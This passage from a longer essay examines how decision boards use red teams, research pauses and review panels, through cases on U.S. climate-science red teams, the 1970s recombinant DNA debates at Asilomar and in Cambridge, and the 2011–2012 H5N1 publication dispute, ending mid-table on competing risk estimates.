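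Scott Pruitt, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took up the idea in 2017. *White House called Pruitt's climate plans 'out of control'* (Bravender, 2018) describes his plan, based on released emails. The EPA would assemble a red team to attack the government's National Climate Assessment, with the assessment's authors and supporting scientists as the blue team. Pruitt had already rejected the assessment's main conclusion, that human activity is the dominant cause of recent warming. A former official said Pruitt wanted to attack the science behind the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health, on which it based its climate rules.

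Koonin was wary of this version and told E&E News (*Pruitt aide wanted to fast-track hire of Obama official*) that he would join only a government-wide effort. White House officials put the plan on hold in December 2017, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2018) reported that John Kelly, the president's chief of staff, had ended it.

A different version went ahead in 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited five researchers, including Koonin and Curry, who doubted parts of mainstream climate science. Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* that they had agreed on condition that no official would have editorial control. They had about two months to write a draft and chose topics that recent assessments had played down or left out.

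That would have been a reasonable brief for a red team, but there was no blue team or referee, and Wright's foreword presented the result as a faithful account of the state of climate science. A commentary from the think tank AEI called it a "red team" report and agreed with Koonin that major assessments had excluded legitimate views, but did not favour duelling assessments.

The EPA cited the report 22 times in a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. More than 85 scientists then wrote a joint rebuttal. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Trump's Energy Department disbands group that sowed doubt about climate change* (2025), they found the report full of errors and thought it misrepresented the science.

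The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires government advisory committees to have fairly balanced membership and to work in the open. Wright dissolved the panel on 3 September. He wrote that it had already brought "much-needed debate", according to Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that later that month Judge William Young refused to issue an injunction but held that the panel was not exempt from the Act.

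Young later ordered the government to release more of the panel's records. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes an email in which a political appointee told the panel that the EPA would wait for its work and include it in the new rule. Officials had set the five researchers' question and deadline to suit a decision already under way, though the researchers may have written every word themselves, as they maintained.

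On 30 January 2026, Young entered judgment that the Energy Department had broken the law. The plaintiffs had asked him to void the panel's creation and the department's use of its report. He instead accepted that disclosing the records had remedied the harm, and he dismissed the EPA from the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February anyway. *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback* (Waldman, 2026) reported that the final rule did not rely on the panel's report "for any aspect" and made a legal argument instead. By then the National Academies had concluded that the evidence of harm had become stronger since 2009. No neutral referee ruled on the panel's criticisms or the replies to them.

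### What makes an exercise useful

A red team can consist entirely of opponents if a capable blue team answers it and both sides accept the referee. Team B's objectives panel faced a weak blue team and had no referee. The Senate committee wanted future panels to represent a broad range of views, which would make their verdicts more informative but could make their criticism less probing. A board can get both informative verdicts and probing criticism by leaving the red team one-sided and balancing the exercise as a whole.

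Red teams work better on specific questions than on broad ones, which may be why Team B's technical panels achieved more than its panel on Soviet objectives. *Can a Red Team Exercise Exorcise the Climate Debate?* (Majkut, 2017) describes a case from 2007, when American intelligence agencies suspected that a building in eastern Syria was a nuclear reactor. One red team had to make the strongest case that it was something else, and the best alternative it found was a fake reactor meant as a decoy. A board can be more confident in a conclusion when people trying hard to find another explanation can offer only an unlikely one.

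Majkut also describes a failed attempt in 2014, when the American Physical Society brought together three mainstream climate scientists and three critics to discuss a set of questions. Most of the discussions broke down over definitions, misunderstandings and plain disagreement, and the physicists watching were poorly placed to judge them. If a board wants judges from outside the field, as Kantrowitz did, those judges need independent advisers who know the subject. Otherwise they may reward the better debater.

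Both teams should have to defend their own claims, and the red team should have the resources to do original work. The Berkeley Earth project began with a suspicion that scientists had exaggerated global warming through the way they processed weather-station data. Its researchers built their own temperature record from the raw data and found no significant bias. Its founder, Richard Muller, had been a sceptic and publicly changed his mind. A board can also ask each team for forecasts that can soon be checked, which partly answers Wallop's complaint that accuracy was ignored. If both teams in 1976 had forecast the number of Soviet bombers and missiles for each of the next five years, later officials would have known whose judgement of hardware to trust, although the forecasts would not have tested either team's judgement of Soviet intentions.

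Publication lets outsiders find mistakes before a decision depends on them. The 2025 panel worked in secret, so its critics first saw the report when the EPA was already using it. Team B's work was also secret, but leaks gave the public a garbled account of it. If some of the information is too dangerous to publish, such as the recipe for a virus, a board can still publish the question, the members' names and the referee's main findings, and let an outside body with security clearance examine the rest.

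A duty to reply prevents a board from using only the findings it likes. Wright invited public comments on the 2025 report but dissolved the panel before it had answered them. According to E&E News' *Disbanded DOE climate group vows to continue work*, Curry said that the five panel members would respond to the serious comments on their own. The EPA said in a footnote that it had dropped the report because of "concerns raised by some commenters", as E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* reported. Unlike a point-by-point reply, that explanation is too vague to show which concerns were right.

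### Equal teams and unequal evidence

WRI's objection is harder to answer than the one about peer review. If 95 out of 100 experts agree, a debate between two teams of three makes the field look evenly split. People who watch the hearings may forget how many experts hold each view.

A court gives a defendant a lawyer even when the prosecution's evidence is overwhelming, because giving both sides an equal chance to argue does not imply that they are equally likely to be right. The number of experts on each side can also mislead, as Goldman argued, if many of them rely on the same source. A red team is a good way to check whether they do. But this defence of equal teams works only if the referee also says how strong each side's evidence is. Listing points of agreement and disagreement, as Koonin's commission would have done, is not enough.

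The referee should estimate how much each successful criticism changes the calculated risk, because the number of successful criticisms doesn't determine whether the board should go ahead. Suppose the company's safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and the red team wins three of ten disputed points. If correcting all three errors raises the figure only to 2%, the board should still go ahead. If correcting just one of them raises it to 6%, the board should stop, even if the blue team won the other nine points.

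An exercise also takes time, and opponents of a decision can demand one just to delay it. A board should agree to one when somebody names a specific claim that could change its decision and that nobody independent has tested. A request to re-examine a whole field of science does not meet that standard.

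## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1979

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked their colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of genetic experiment that had only recently become possible. They knew of no accident, but they were worried about the risks and wanted time to work out how to do the research safely. Over the next five years, an international conference, a federal agency and a city council each had to decide how fast the work should go.

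### The technique and the fears

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, by the biochemist Maxine Singer (1977), describes a typical experiment. A researcher starts with a vector, a piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell, usually a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) or the DNA of a virus. An enzyme cuts the vector open and leaves "sticky" ends. The researcher cuts up DNA from another species, such as a frog, in the same way, and its fragments stick to the open ends of the vector. A second enzyme seals the joins. The researcher then puts the combined DNA into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the frog DNA each time it divides.

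The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The main fears, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, were that a new gene might make a harmless microbe resistant to antibiotics, able to produce a dangerous toxin or able to cause cancer. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) counts eleven hazards that scientists were discussing by 1973. One was the shotgun experiment, in which a researcher cuts up all of an animal's DNA and puts fragments into bacteria without knowing what they do.

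There was also some reason for calm, because most laboratories used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been kept in laboratories since the 1920s and rarely settles in the human bowel. But nobody had tested whether foreign genes could change that, and many of the researchers had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes laboratories where people sucked cultures into pipettes with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths.

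### From a phone call to a pause

The alarm began in 1971 with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, who was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to get the virus's DNA to copy itself in *E. coli*, and described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, an instructor, telephoned Berg to object to putting a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work.

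Private restraint did not always work so well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections, and wanted anyone who received samples to agree to take precautions. According to Fredrickson, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and then head of Cold Spring Harbor, responded by listing ways he could force Lewis to hand over the samples. The NIH later backed a written agreement for recipients, but a number of them broke it. Lewis (1974) warned in a letter to Berg that scientists who would not support voluntary controls were ensuring the regulation they opposed.

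In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. He was speaking at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal scientific meetings. Two listeners asked the chairs, Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the remaining attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee. They also agreed to publish their letter, which *Science* printed that September.

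The Academy turned to Berg, who met six other scientists for a single day in April 1974. Their report, published in July, asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would:

- make plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have; or
- join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

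It also asked researchers to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial vectors, and called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting early in 1975.

This request had most of what a good pause order needs. It applied only to named experiments. The pause would last until the hazards were better evaluated or there were adequate methods of preventing spread, and the request set an approximate date for a meeting to consider the question. It did not specify what would happen if the participants failed to agree.

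In *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer*, Yanow (1979) asked Singer whether she regretted the pause, which most people called a moratorium. Singer said she did not, because a laboratory could decide to use the technique one day and start the next, so the work would have spread before anyone had finished discussing it. She thought that if each experiment had taken a year to set up, scientists could have had the discussion without stopping.

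Berg was less careful about whose work the request stopped. He had chosen a committee of cancer researchers and had reportedly turned down Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator at Stanford, for it. When Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had attended, he threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him, Boyer and two others to sign the report. A board that leaves out the people it is about to restrict can expect objections like Cohen's, and Berg was lucky that this one came before publication.

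Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, found no known violation of the pause. That is impressive for a request with no legal force, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The pause lasted only seven months and covered a few experiments, and the people asking for it included leaders of a small field.

### How Asilomar reached its decision

The promised meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg decided whom to invite. About 90 of the scientists were American and about 60 came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

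The organisers had asked three working groups to draft rules in advance. Richard Novick's group on plasmids brought a long, strict report. Donald Brown's group, on DNA from animals and other complex organisms, put all shotgun experiments in its highest hazard class. This dismayed researchers because few laboratories were secure enough to do such experiments.

Aaron Shatkin's group on animal viruses misunderstood the schedule and wrote its report on the Sunday night before the meeting opened. Seven members signed *Preparation and Use of Recombinant Molecules Involving Animal Virus Genomes*, which accepted that safer vectors were needed but recommended going ahead without them, under existing rules for research on cancer viruses. Lewis disagreed and added a one-page minority report saying that experiments with animal viruses should wait until someone had developed vectors that were safe at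 least in theory. A day later the group issued an amended report, now with eight signatures, that endorsed safer organisms as well as secure laboratories. Lewis may not have caused the majority's shift alone, since other speakers were also pressing for safer organisms, but his page let the whole conference see exactly what the majority had left out.

The plasmid report had a rougher reception. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, demanded a show of hands from its writers to see who had handled bacteria capable of causing epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, now wanted to end the pause without strict rules. According to a first-person account published by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1976), he argued that nobody could effectively regulate work on known germs, so it made no sense to write rules for dangers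 that scientists could measure even less well.

Some of the most useful evidence had little effect. Novick's report included calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become a dangerous germ, and Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that the strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Unlike the groups in the hidden-profile experiments, people at Asilomar had the crucial facts on paper. But according to Fredrickson, the volume of material overwhelmed them, and the debate moved too fast for them to take in the calculations.

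On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin described how an injured worker might sue for negligence and suggested that the secretary of labour might have the final word on the rules. The session made the scientists more determined to agree, to show the world that they could finish what they had started, though it gave them no new information about the hazards.

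The organising committee worked through the night on a draft. When the last session opened at 8:30 the next morning, Berg had until noon to get it accepted. Someone asked whether they would vote on every paragraph, and Berg said he would prefer something less formal. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed testing opinion on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands.

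Brenner's test vote from the floor helped the meeting by separating the question of whether to resume from the much harder question of how. People who had argued for three days discovered that they agreed on the first. The rest of the morning went less well. Participants fought over definitions and containment levels, and one complained that the committee had "prostituted" his group's statement. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole document. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

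This vote makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Anderson, one of the harshest critics of the meeting, voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. The voters had also heard the same talks, and most of them wanted to get back to work, so their votes were far from independent. The published summary also left out the dissenters' reasons. Lewis was able to submit a written objection on the second day, but the people who lost the final vote could register theirs only by raising their hands. A page from Watson and Cohen on why they thought the rules were too strict would have been useful to the governments and funding agencies the conference was advising.

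### Containment between yes and no

*Trust in Science* describes how studying the hazards might require the very experiments that a cautious person would forbid. Containment offered a way to run such experiments with less risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory with equipment such as air filters and safety cabinets. Biological containment uses organisms that could not survive outside it.

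Brenner led a session on biological containment on the second afternoon. Researchers could use a host bacterium that dies in natural surroundings and a vector that cannot move into other bacteria. The idea was not completely new, but his enthusiasm got people working on it. That night, specialists in the lambda virus stayed up late and had designed a safer vector on paper by morning. This was probably the meeting's best result. Participants who feared an escape and those who wanted to resume had been arguing over how much risk to accept, and now they had a way to reduce it.

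The *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings*, the draft that the organisers put to the last session, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Standards would start high, and scientists would revise them as they learned more.

| Containment | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Putting DNA from plants, insects or frogs into bacteria | Laboratory coats, mechanical pipettes, no eating, cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
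| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, safety cabinets, lower air pressure than outside, and vectors designed for safety |
| High | Inserting genes likely to produce a toxin | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, and vectors designed for safety |

The statement also largely met Lewis's demand. It put most experiments that joined animal-virus DNA to bacterial vectors in the moderate class, which required safer vectors.

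The scheme had two weaknesses. First, the estimates of risk were mostly guesses. The conference treated mammal DNA as more dangerous than frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain viruses that infect people, but nobody had measured the difference. Second, the safer organisms did not exist yet. Researchers who were allowed to do moderate-risk experiments only with a safe vector had to wait for someone to make one. For them, approval in practice meant a longer pause with a clear condition for ending it.

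### The federal guidelines and their relaxation

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met as the conference was ending, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed in June 1976, after a public hearing. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required air locks and showers for the most dangerous work. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 was standard K-12. EK2 was a weakened version, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animals or people.

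The EK2 standard gave good protection against small accidents. If a worker swallowed 1,000 of the bacteria, the chance that even one would survive was about 1 in 100,000. It gave much less protection against a large spill, because a dense ten-litre culture can hold about 10 trillion bacteria, of which about 100,000 would survive. This was a good reason for the guidelines to require physical containment as well, and to limit experiments with DNA known to make harmful products to ten litres.

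Researchers still could not use DNA from the more dangerous germs, insert genes for the deadliest toxins, release modified organisms into the environment, or give microbes a new drug resistance that might undermine treatment.

The guidelines were not law, but most of the money for this research came from the NIH and the National Science Foundation. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters suggests that scientists were likely to follow the guidelines because they could otherwise lose their grants. A board without control over funding should not expect the same compliance.

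The guidelines' worst fault was that they contained no procedure for making revisions. They called for a review at least once a year, but the NIH could change them only by rewriting the whole document at once. Walters thinks this may have been a bigger problem than the strictness of the original rules. A proposal to relax one requirement could look like an attempt to break a promise.

Rigid rules could make the work less safe. Early in 1977, Axel Ullrich at UCSF used a new plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene. The advisory committee had approved the plasmid, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, and Ullrich apparently did not know he needed both. The university's scientists consulted the NIH, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the experiment with a certified vector that, according to Cook-Deegan, worked less well and was less safe. The director certified the original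 plasmid that July.

Meanwhile, the evidence was becoming more reassuring. In 1977, participants at a risk-assessment meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, drew on the knowledge of infectious disease that Anderson had found lacking at Asilomar. They concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. By that autumn, Berg no longer thought the evidence supported his original concern.

Direct tests came more slowly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and tested whether the result could infect mice. Most scientists found the results reassuring, but critics thought some of them were worrying. Researchers also found that weakened strains survived in people at higher levels than predicted. These experiments might have come sooner under looser rules, because the rules that restricted potentially dangerous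 experiments also made it hard to test whether they were dangerous. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, writes that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out how large the risks were.

The first substantial relaxation came at the end of 1978, and the revised guidelines appeared in the first week of January 1979. They finally included procedures for changing the rules. The NIH director could make minor changes himself, more important ones required notice and discussion by the advisory committee, and major ones required at least 30 days of public comment. Local committees could now approve experiments without asking the NIH first. After a further delay, the rules loosened quickly, and by about 1982 little central oversight of laboratory work remained.

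The advisory committee also grew, from 11 or 12 members, two of them representing the public, to 25 with many more lay members. Singer told Yanow that the new committee was polarised and slow, and that the government department in charge of appointments had at first rejected the biologist David Baltimore as a "proponent" of the research, although he had helped to start the moratorium. Walters, who later served on the committee, thinks the broader membership helped the public to accept it. Both may be right, because lay members can make a committee more trustworthy without making it better at judging plasmids, and Singer was largely complaining that they were asked to judge them.

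### How Cambridge decided

Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave its lay people a different task and much more time. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory there. Some of its biologists objected, and the city council held two public hearings, the first on 23 June, the day the NIH announced its guidelines.

The hearing went badly. A Cambridge Day retrospective published 50 years later reports that councillors asked scientists whether there was zero risk, and that the scientists' answers about probabilities did not satisfy the audience. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. Robert Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls that many people took the scientists' own moratorium as an admission of guilt. Singer, who testified, thought some opponents were using the issue to pursue other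 political aims.

On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion* (1976) by Science for the People. This group of radical scientists wanted a much broader halt, and complained that the less restricted P1 and P2 work could continue although nobody had measured which experiments were riskier. They also said Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides at the hearings.

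The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Cambridge Day counts seven members, though reports at the time gave eight or nine. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development. None had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months, or roughly 35 times. Like the judges in Kantrowitz's proposed science court, they heard arguments from both sides, but they were lay people and could recommend a policy as well as make findings of fact.

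The council extended the moratorium while the board worked. The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. The most important was that all P3 experiments had to use at least an EK2 host. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that this requirement came from a study at the University of Michigan. The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, explained that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra precaution would cause researchers little trouble. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city also went beyond the NIH rules by requiring safety training and putting representatives of laboratory technicians on the oversight committees.

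The biologist George Wald opposed the research, but he said the board had educated itself successfully and shown sober judgement. Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed, although he thought the EK2 condition was stricter than necessary. The board had just recommended against what Wald wanted, and praise from people who lose a decision is better evidence for a procedure than praise from people who win.

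Vellucci wanted to extend the moratorium by another 90 days, and the council agreed to 30. The extra month did not delay Harvard, whose new laboratories would not be ready until May or June, but it did delay MIT, where some laboratories were already finished. In February 1977 the council considered the final rules. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations. He filed an affidavit to record that he still opposed the research. Barbara Ackerman, who had guided the proposals through the council, said that scientists who could not do the research in Cambridge would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

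The council split 5–4 in July, but by February it agreed unanimously, at least on what to do. The review board probably deserves much of the credit. Its members weren't trying to build a laboratory or win an election, and they had time to learn the subject. They also had an easier choice than the council had faced in July, because the federal guidelines already laid out a middle option in detail.

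Cambridge Day reports that supporters of the research had both the better data and the more polished argument. It is hard to know which persuaded the Cambridge board's members, and that is one reason for caution about the board's method. The board made its task easier by borrowing conditions from other reviews instead of estimating the risks itself.

### Who was missing and what went undiscussed

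The historian Sheldon Krimsky has criticised Asilomar's choice of participants, unclear way of reaching decisions, narrow agenda and handling of dissent. Fredrickson reports that Krimsky's suggestions included asking health organisations for nominations, inviting papers from anyone and bringing in environmental and workplace-safety groups. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who recalls voting no, thought the meeting lacked ecologists, and Anderson thought it lacked people who understood infection.

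Anderson's complaint seems the most serious for the quality of the decision, because the main question was whether a laboratory strain of gut bacteria could spread disease, and most people at the meeting were experts in splicing genes. Specialists in infection answered the question fairly quickly at Falmouth. The other absences matter more for fairness. Laboratory technicians and neighbours would have borne much of the risk but had no vote at Asilomar. Members of Science for the People asked the conference in an open letter to continue the moratorium until the public had a larger role. The organisers distributed copies, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

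The agenda was also narrow. The provisional statement is about accidents. It omits biological weapons, although Peterson lists deliberate misuse among the fears of the time, and it mentions large-scale industrial use mainly as a harder problem for later. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, treats public health and commercialisation as the two central controversies that gene cloning raised. Cohen and Boyer both spoke at Asilomar, and their universities later held a patent on one of the main techniques.

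Krimsky accepts that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues. Three and a half days were barely enough to agree on containment, and a debate about weapons and patents could easily have taken all that time. A board can reasonably take the urgent question first, but it should then say who will deal with the others and when. The statement did this for safety research and national guidelines but not for weapons or patents.

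### Were the restrictions needed?

No known public health crisis has come from recombinant DNA, and Cambridge now has about 130 biotechnology companies with permits for biological research. These outcomes do not prove that the scientists and the city used a good procedure, because if the technique was safe all along, a reckless board would have had the same results.

Years without a disaster are stronger evidence that the technique is safe when the rules are loose than when they are strict. Suppose someone in 1975 thought there was a 10% chance that the technique was dangerous, and that if it was, the chance of an obvious disaster in any ten years would be 50% under loose rules and 10% under strict ones. Ten years without a disaster under strict rules would lower the 10% estimate only to about 9%, because the rules would probably have prevented a disaster even if the technique were dangerous.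 Four decades without one under loose rules would lower it to less than 1%. Roughly that much time has passed since the rules were loosened, so the restrictions on ordinary experiments probably prevented very little harm.

Watson concluded that the moratorium had been a mistake, and Singer believed that Cohen agreed. Singer, Berg, Baltimore and Norton Zinder, another of the 1974 signers, more or less agreed that it had been right, although Singer regretted many of the consequences. Fredrickson argues that a fair judgement has to ignore the absence of disasters and the later benefits, because nobody knew about either in 1975. That seems correct. Given what people knew then, delaying a small set of experiments by a few months was a modest sacrifice. The pause produced little new evidence about the hazards, so its option value came mainly from giving people time to find a better option, biological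 containment.

The years after Asilomar are harder to defend. Walters estimates that the conference and the NIH committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most, and calls the caution behind the delay at least partly prudent. But some of the delay could have been avoided even with what was known at the time. The NIH could have included a procedure for revision in the first guidelines. The reasoning that reassured participants at the Falmouth meeting in 1977 was similar to calculations in the plasmid group's report, which the participants at Asilomar had two years earlier.

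## Gain-of-function research, 2011–2026

In 1974, scientists paused recombinant DNA work before doing the experiments that worried them. In the autumn of 2011, however, the American biosecurity board NSABB received two papers on experiments that were already finished, so its first decision was about publication.

Both papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the virus had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had each made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Both scientists wanted to know which changes health officials should watch for in wild viruses.

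### From redaction to a split vote

NSABB's members thought the world needed to know that H5N1 could become able to spread among mammals, which had been uncertain until then, but that the details would let someone else make such a virus. So they advised the journals to publish the main findings and leave out the methods, which only vetted experts would see. The government accepted this advice. In early 2012, flu researchers also announced a voluntary 60-day pause on similar experiments, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

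At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, the two scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their results, and the participants favoured full publication. Meanwhile, officials had concluded that a system for sharing the details only with selected experts would be too difficult to run. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that this effectively ruled out redaction. When the government asked NSABB to reconsider, the board's members had to choose between full publication and none.

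Any member who still preferred redaction had to vote for a second choice, so it is unclear from the count how many members had changed their minds about the danger. Alongside its vote, the board called for the same controlled-access system that officials had just judged impractical.

NSABB met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Its members read the revised papers, questioned both scientists, heard from health officials, flu researchers, journal editors and security experts, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The board set out both sides' reasons for the split vote.

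| Question | The 12 | The 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | No, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both deadly and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the virus did spread and seemed as deadly as the strain it came from |
| Would it help health officials? | It could improve surveillance, risk assessment and decisions about vaccine stockpiles | Probably not soon, because wild viruses may evolve differently and existing surveillance could not catch a fast-spreading virus in time |
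| Would withholding it do harm? | It could damage international cooperation on flu | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of sharing these data were unlikely to be fully realised soon |

The six also worried that officials might concentrate on the laboratory's mutations and miss more important ones in nature.

Their first disagreement with the majority was a factual one about how deadly Fouchier's virus was, and the evidence came from a few ferrets. None of the six that caught the virus through the air died, but all six that received it directly into the windpipe did, as did all six given the original strain that way. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby later pointed out that no deaths among six animals is consistent with a true death rate of up to 46%. Both the majority's reading and the minority's were therefore reasonable.

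The scientists' own account had also changed. Fouchier had first described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but the revised paper stressed that the airborne virus had not killed ferrets. Michael Imperiale, an NSABB member, complained that the original paper had led the board to believe the opposite. A board in this position should get a written list of what changed between drafts and find out whether each change comes from new data or new wording.

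The six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper voted to publish Kawaoka's, which they thought less dangerous because he had used less virulent strains. They did not oppose all such research, so their objection to Fouchier's paper carries more weight. NSABB also published their reasons alongside the majority's, which did not happen for the dissenters at Asilomar. Whether 12 of 18 votes should have been enough to approve Fouchier's paper depends on where the board placed the burden of proof, and its standing rule favoured publication.

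### The complaint about who was heard

On 12 April Michael Osterholm, a board member who ran an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, wrote to the NIH in a letter that soon leaked that the meeting had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said that most of the experts who spoke did this kind of research and had an interest in the outcome, that nobody from front-line flu surveillance had attended, and that the organisers had not invited the disinterested scientists he had recommended. He called the classified briefing useless. He warned that redaction would come up again, because he had heard Fouchier describe a further result that might be even more sensitive.

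Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom the board reported, denied steering it. According to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies*, she said that there was "no 'right answer'" that her office wanted, that Osterholm had suggested no speakers to it, and that many members had found the briefing thorough and helpful.

They contradicted each other about whether Osterholm had suggested any names, a dispute that a written record of nominations would have prevented. His complaint about surveillance matters more, because the majority relied partly on the paper's value to people who track flu in animals and patients. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reports that evidence of this value helped change the vote. The people who track flu could have told the board whether they had the staff and equipment to use the data.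 A recent analysis by *Nature* had suggested that they would need other kinds of support first. Osterholm described himself as a supporter of this kind of research, so his letter is hard to dismiss as an opponent's attempt to reargue the case.

Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2012 and Fouchier's in *Science* in June. The dispute then moved from publication to whether anyone should do such experiments at all.

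### Two estimates 40 million times apart

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used past laboratory infections to estimate the risk of a pandemic. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories that handled the most tightly regulated germs and toxins reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. These occurred over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Based on simple models, they put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

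They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which comes to 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article first printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, which an erratum later corrected. The expected toll is therefore about 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. The result might be too high, because most of this work took place in laboratories with extra protection, or because a virus adapted to ferrets might not spread among people. It might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, whose infections they had not counted.

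Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an infection would be passed on from his laboratory far less often than once in 33 billion years. He started from the same accident reports but multiplied the risk by a reduction factor for each of his precautions.

Most of Fouchier's calculation is per person, so comparing these estimates requires converting his to laboratory-years. He puts the chance of an infection that spreads at no more than 3 in a trillion per person-year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so this is 3 in 100 billion per laboratory-year, or once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure, before rounding, is 0.12% per laboratory-year, which is about 40 million times higher. The lower figures differ by the same factor.

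The whole gap comes from seven steps.

| Step | How far it lowers Fouchier's estimate | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only virus infections, of which there were none, and only his ten workers | 14 times | He left out infections with bacteria but kept the years that laboratories spent working on bacteria |
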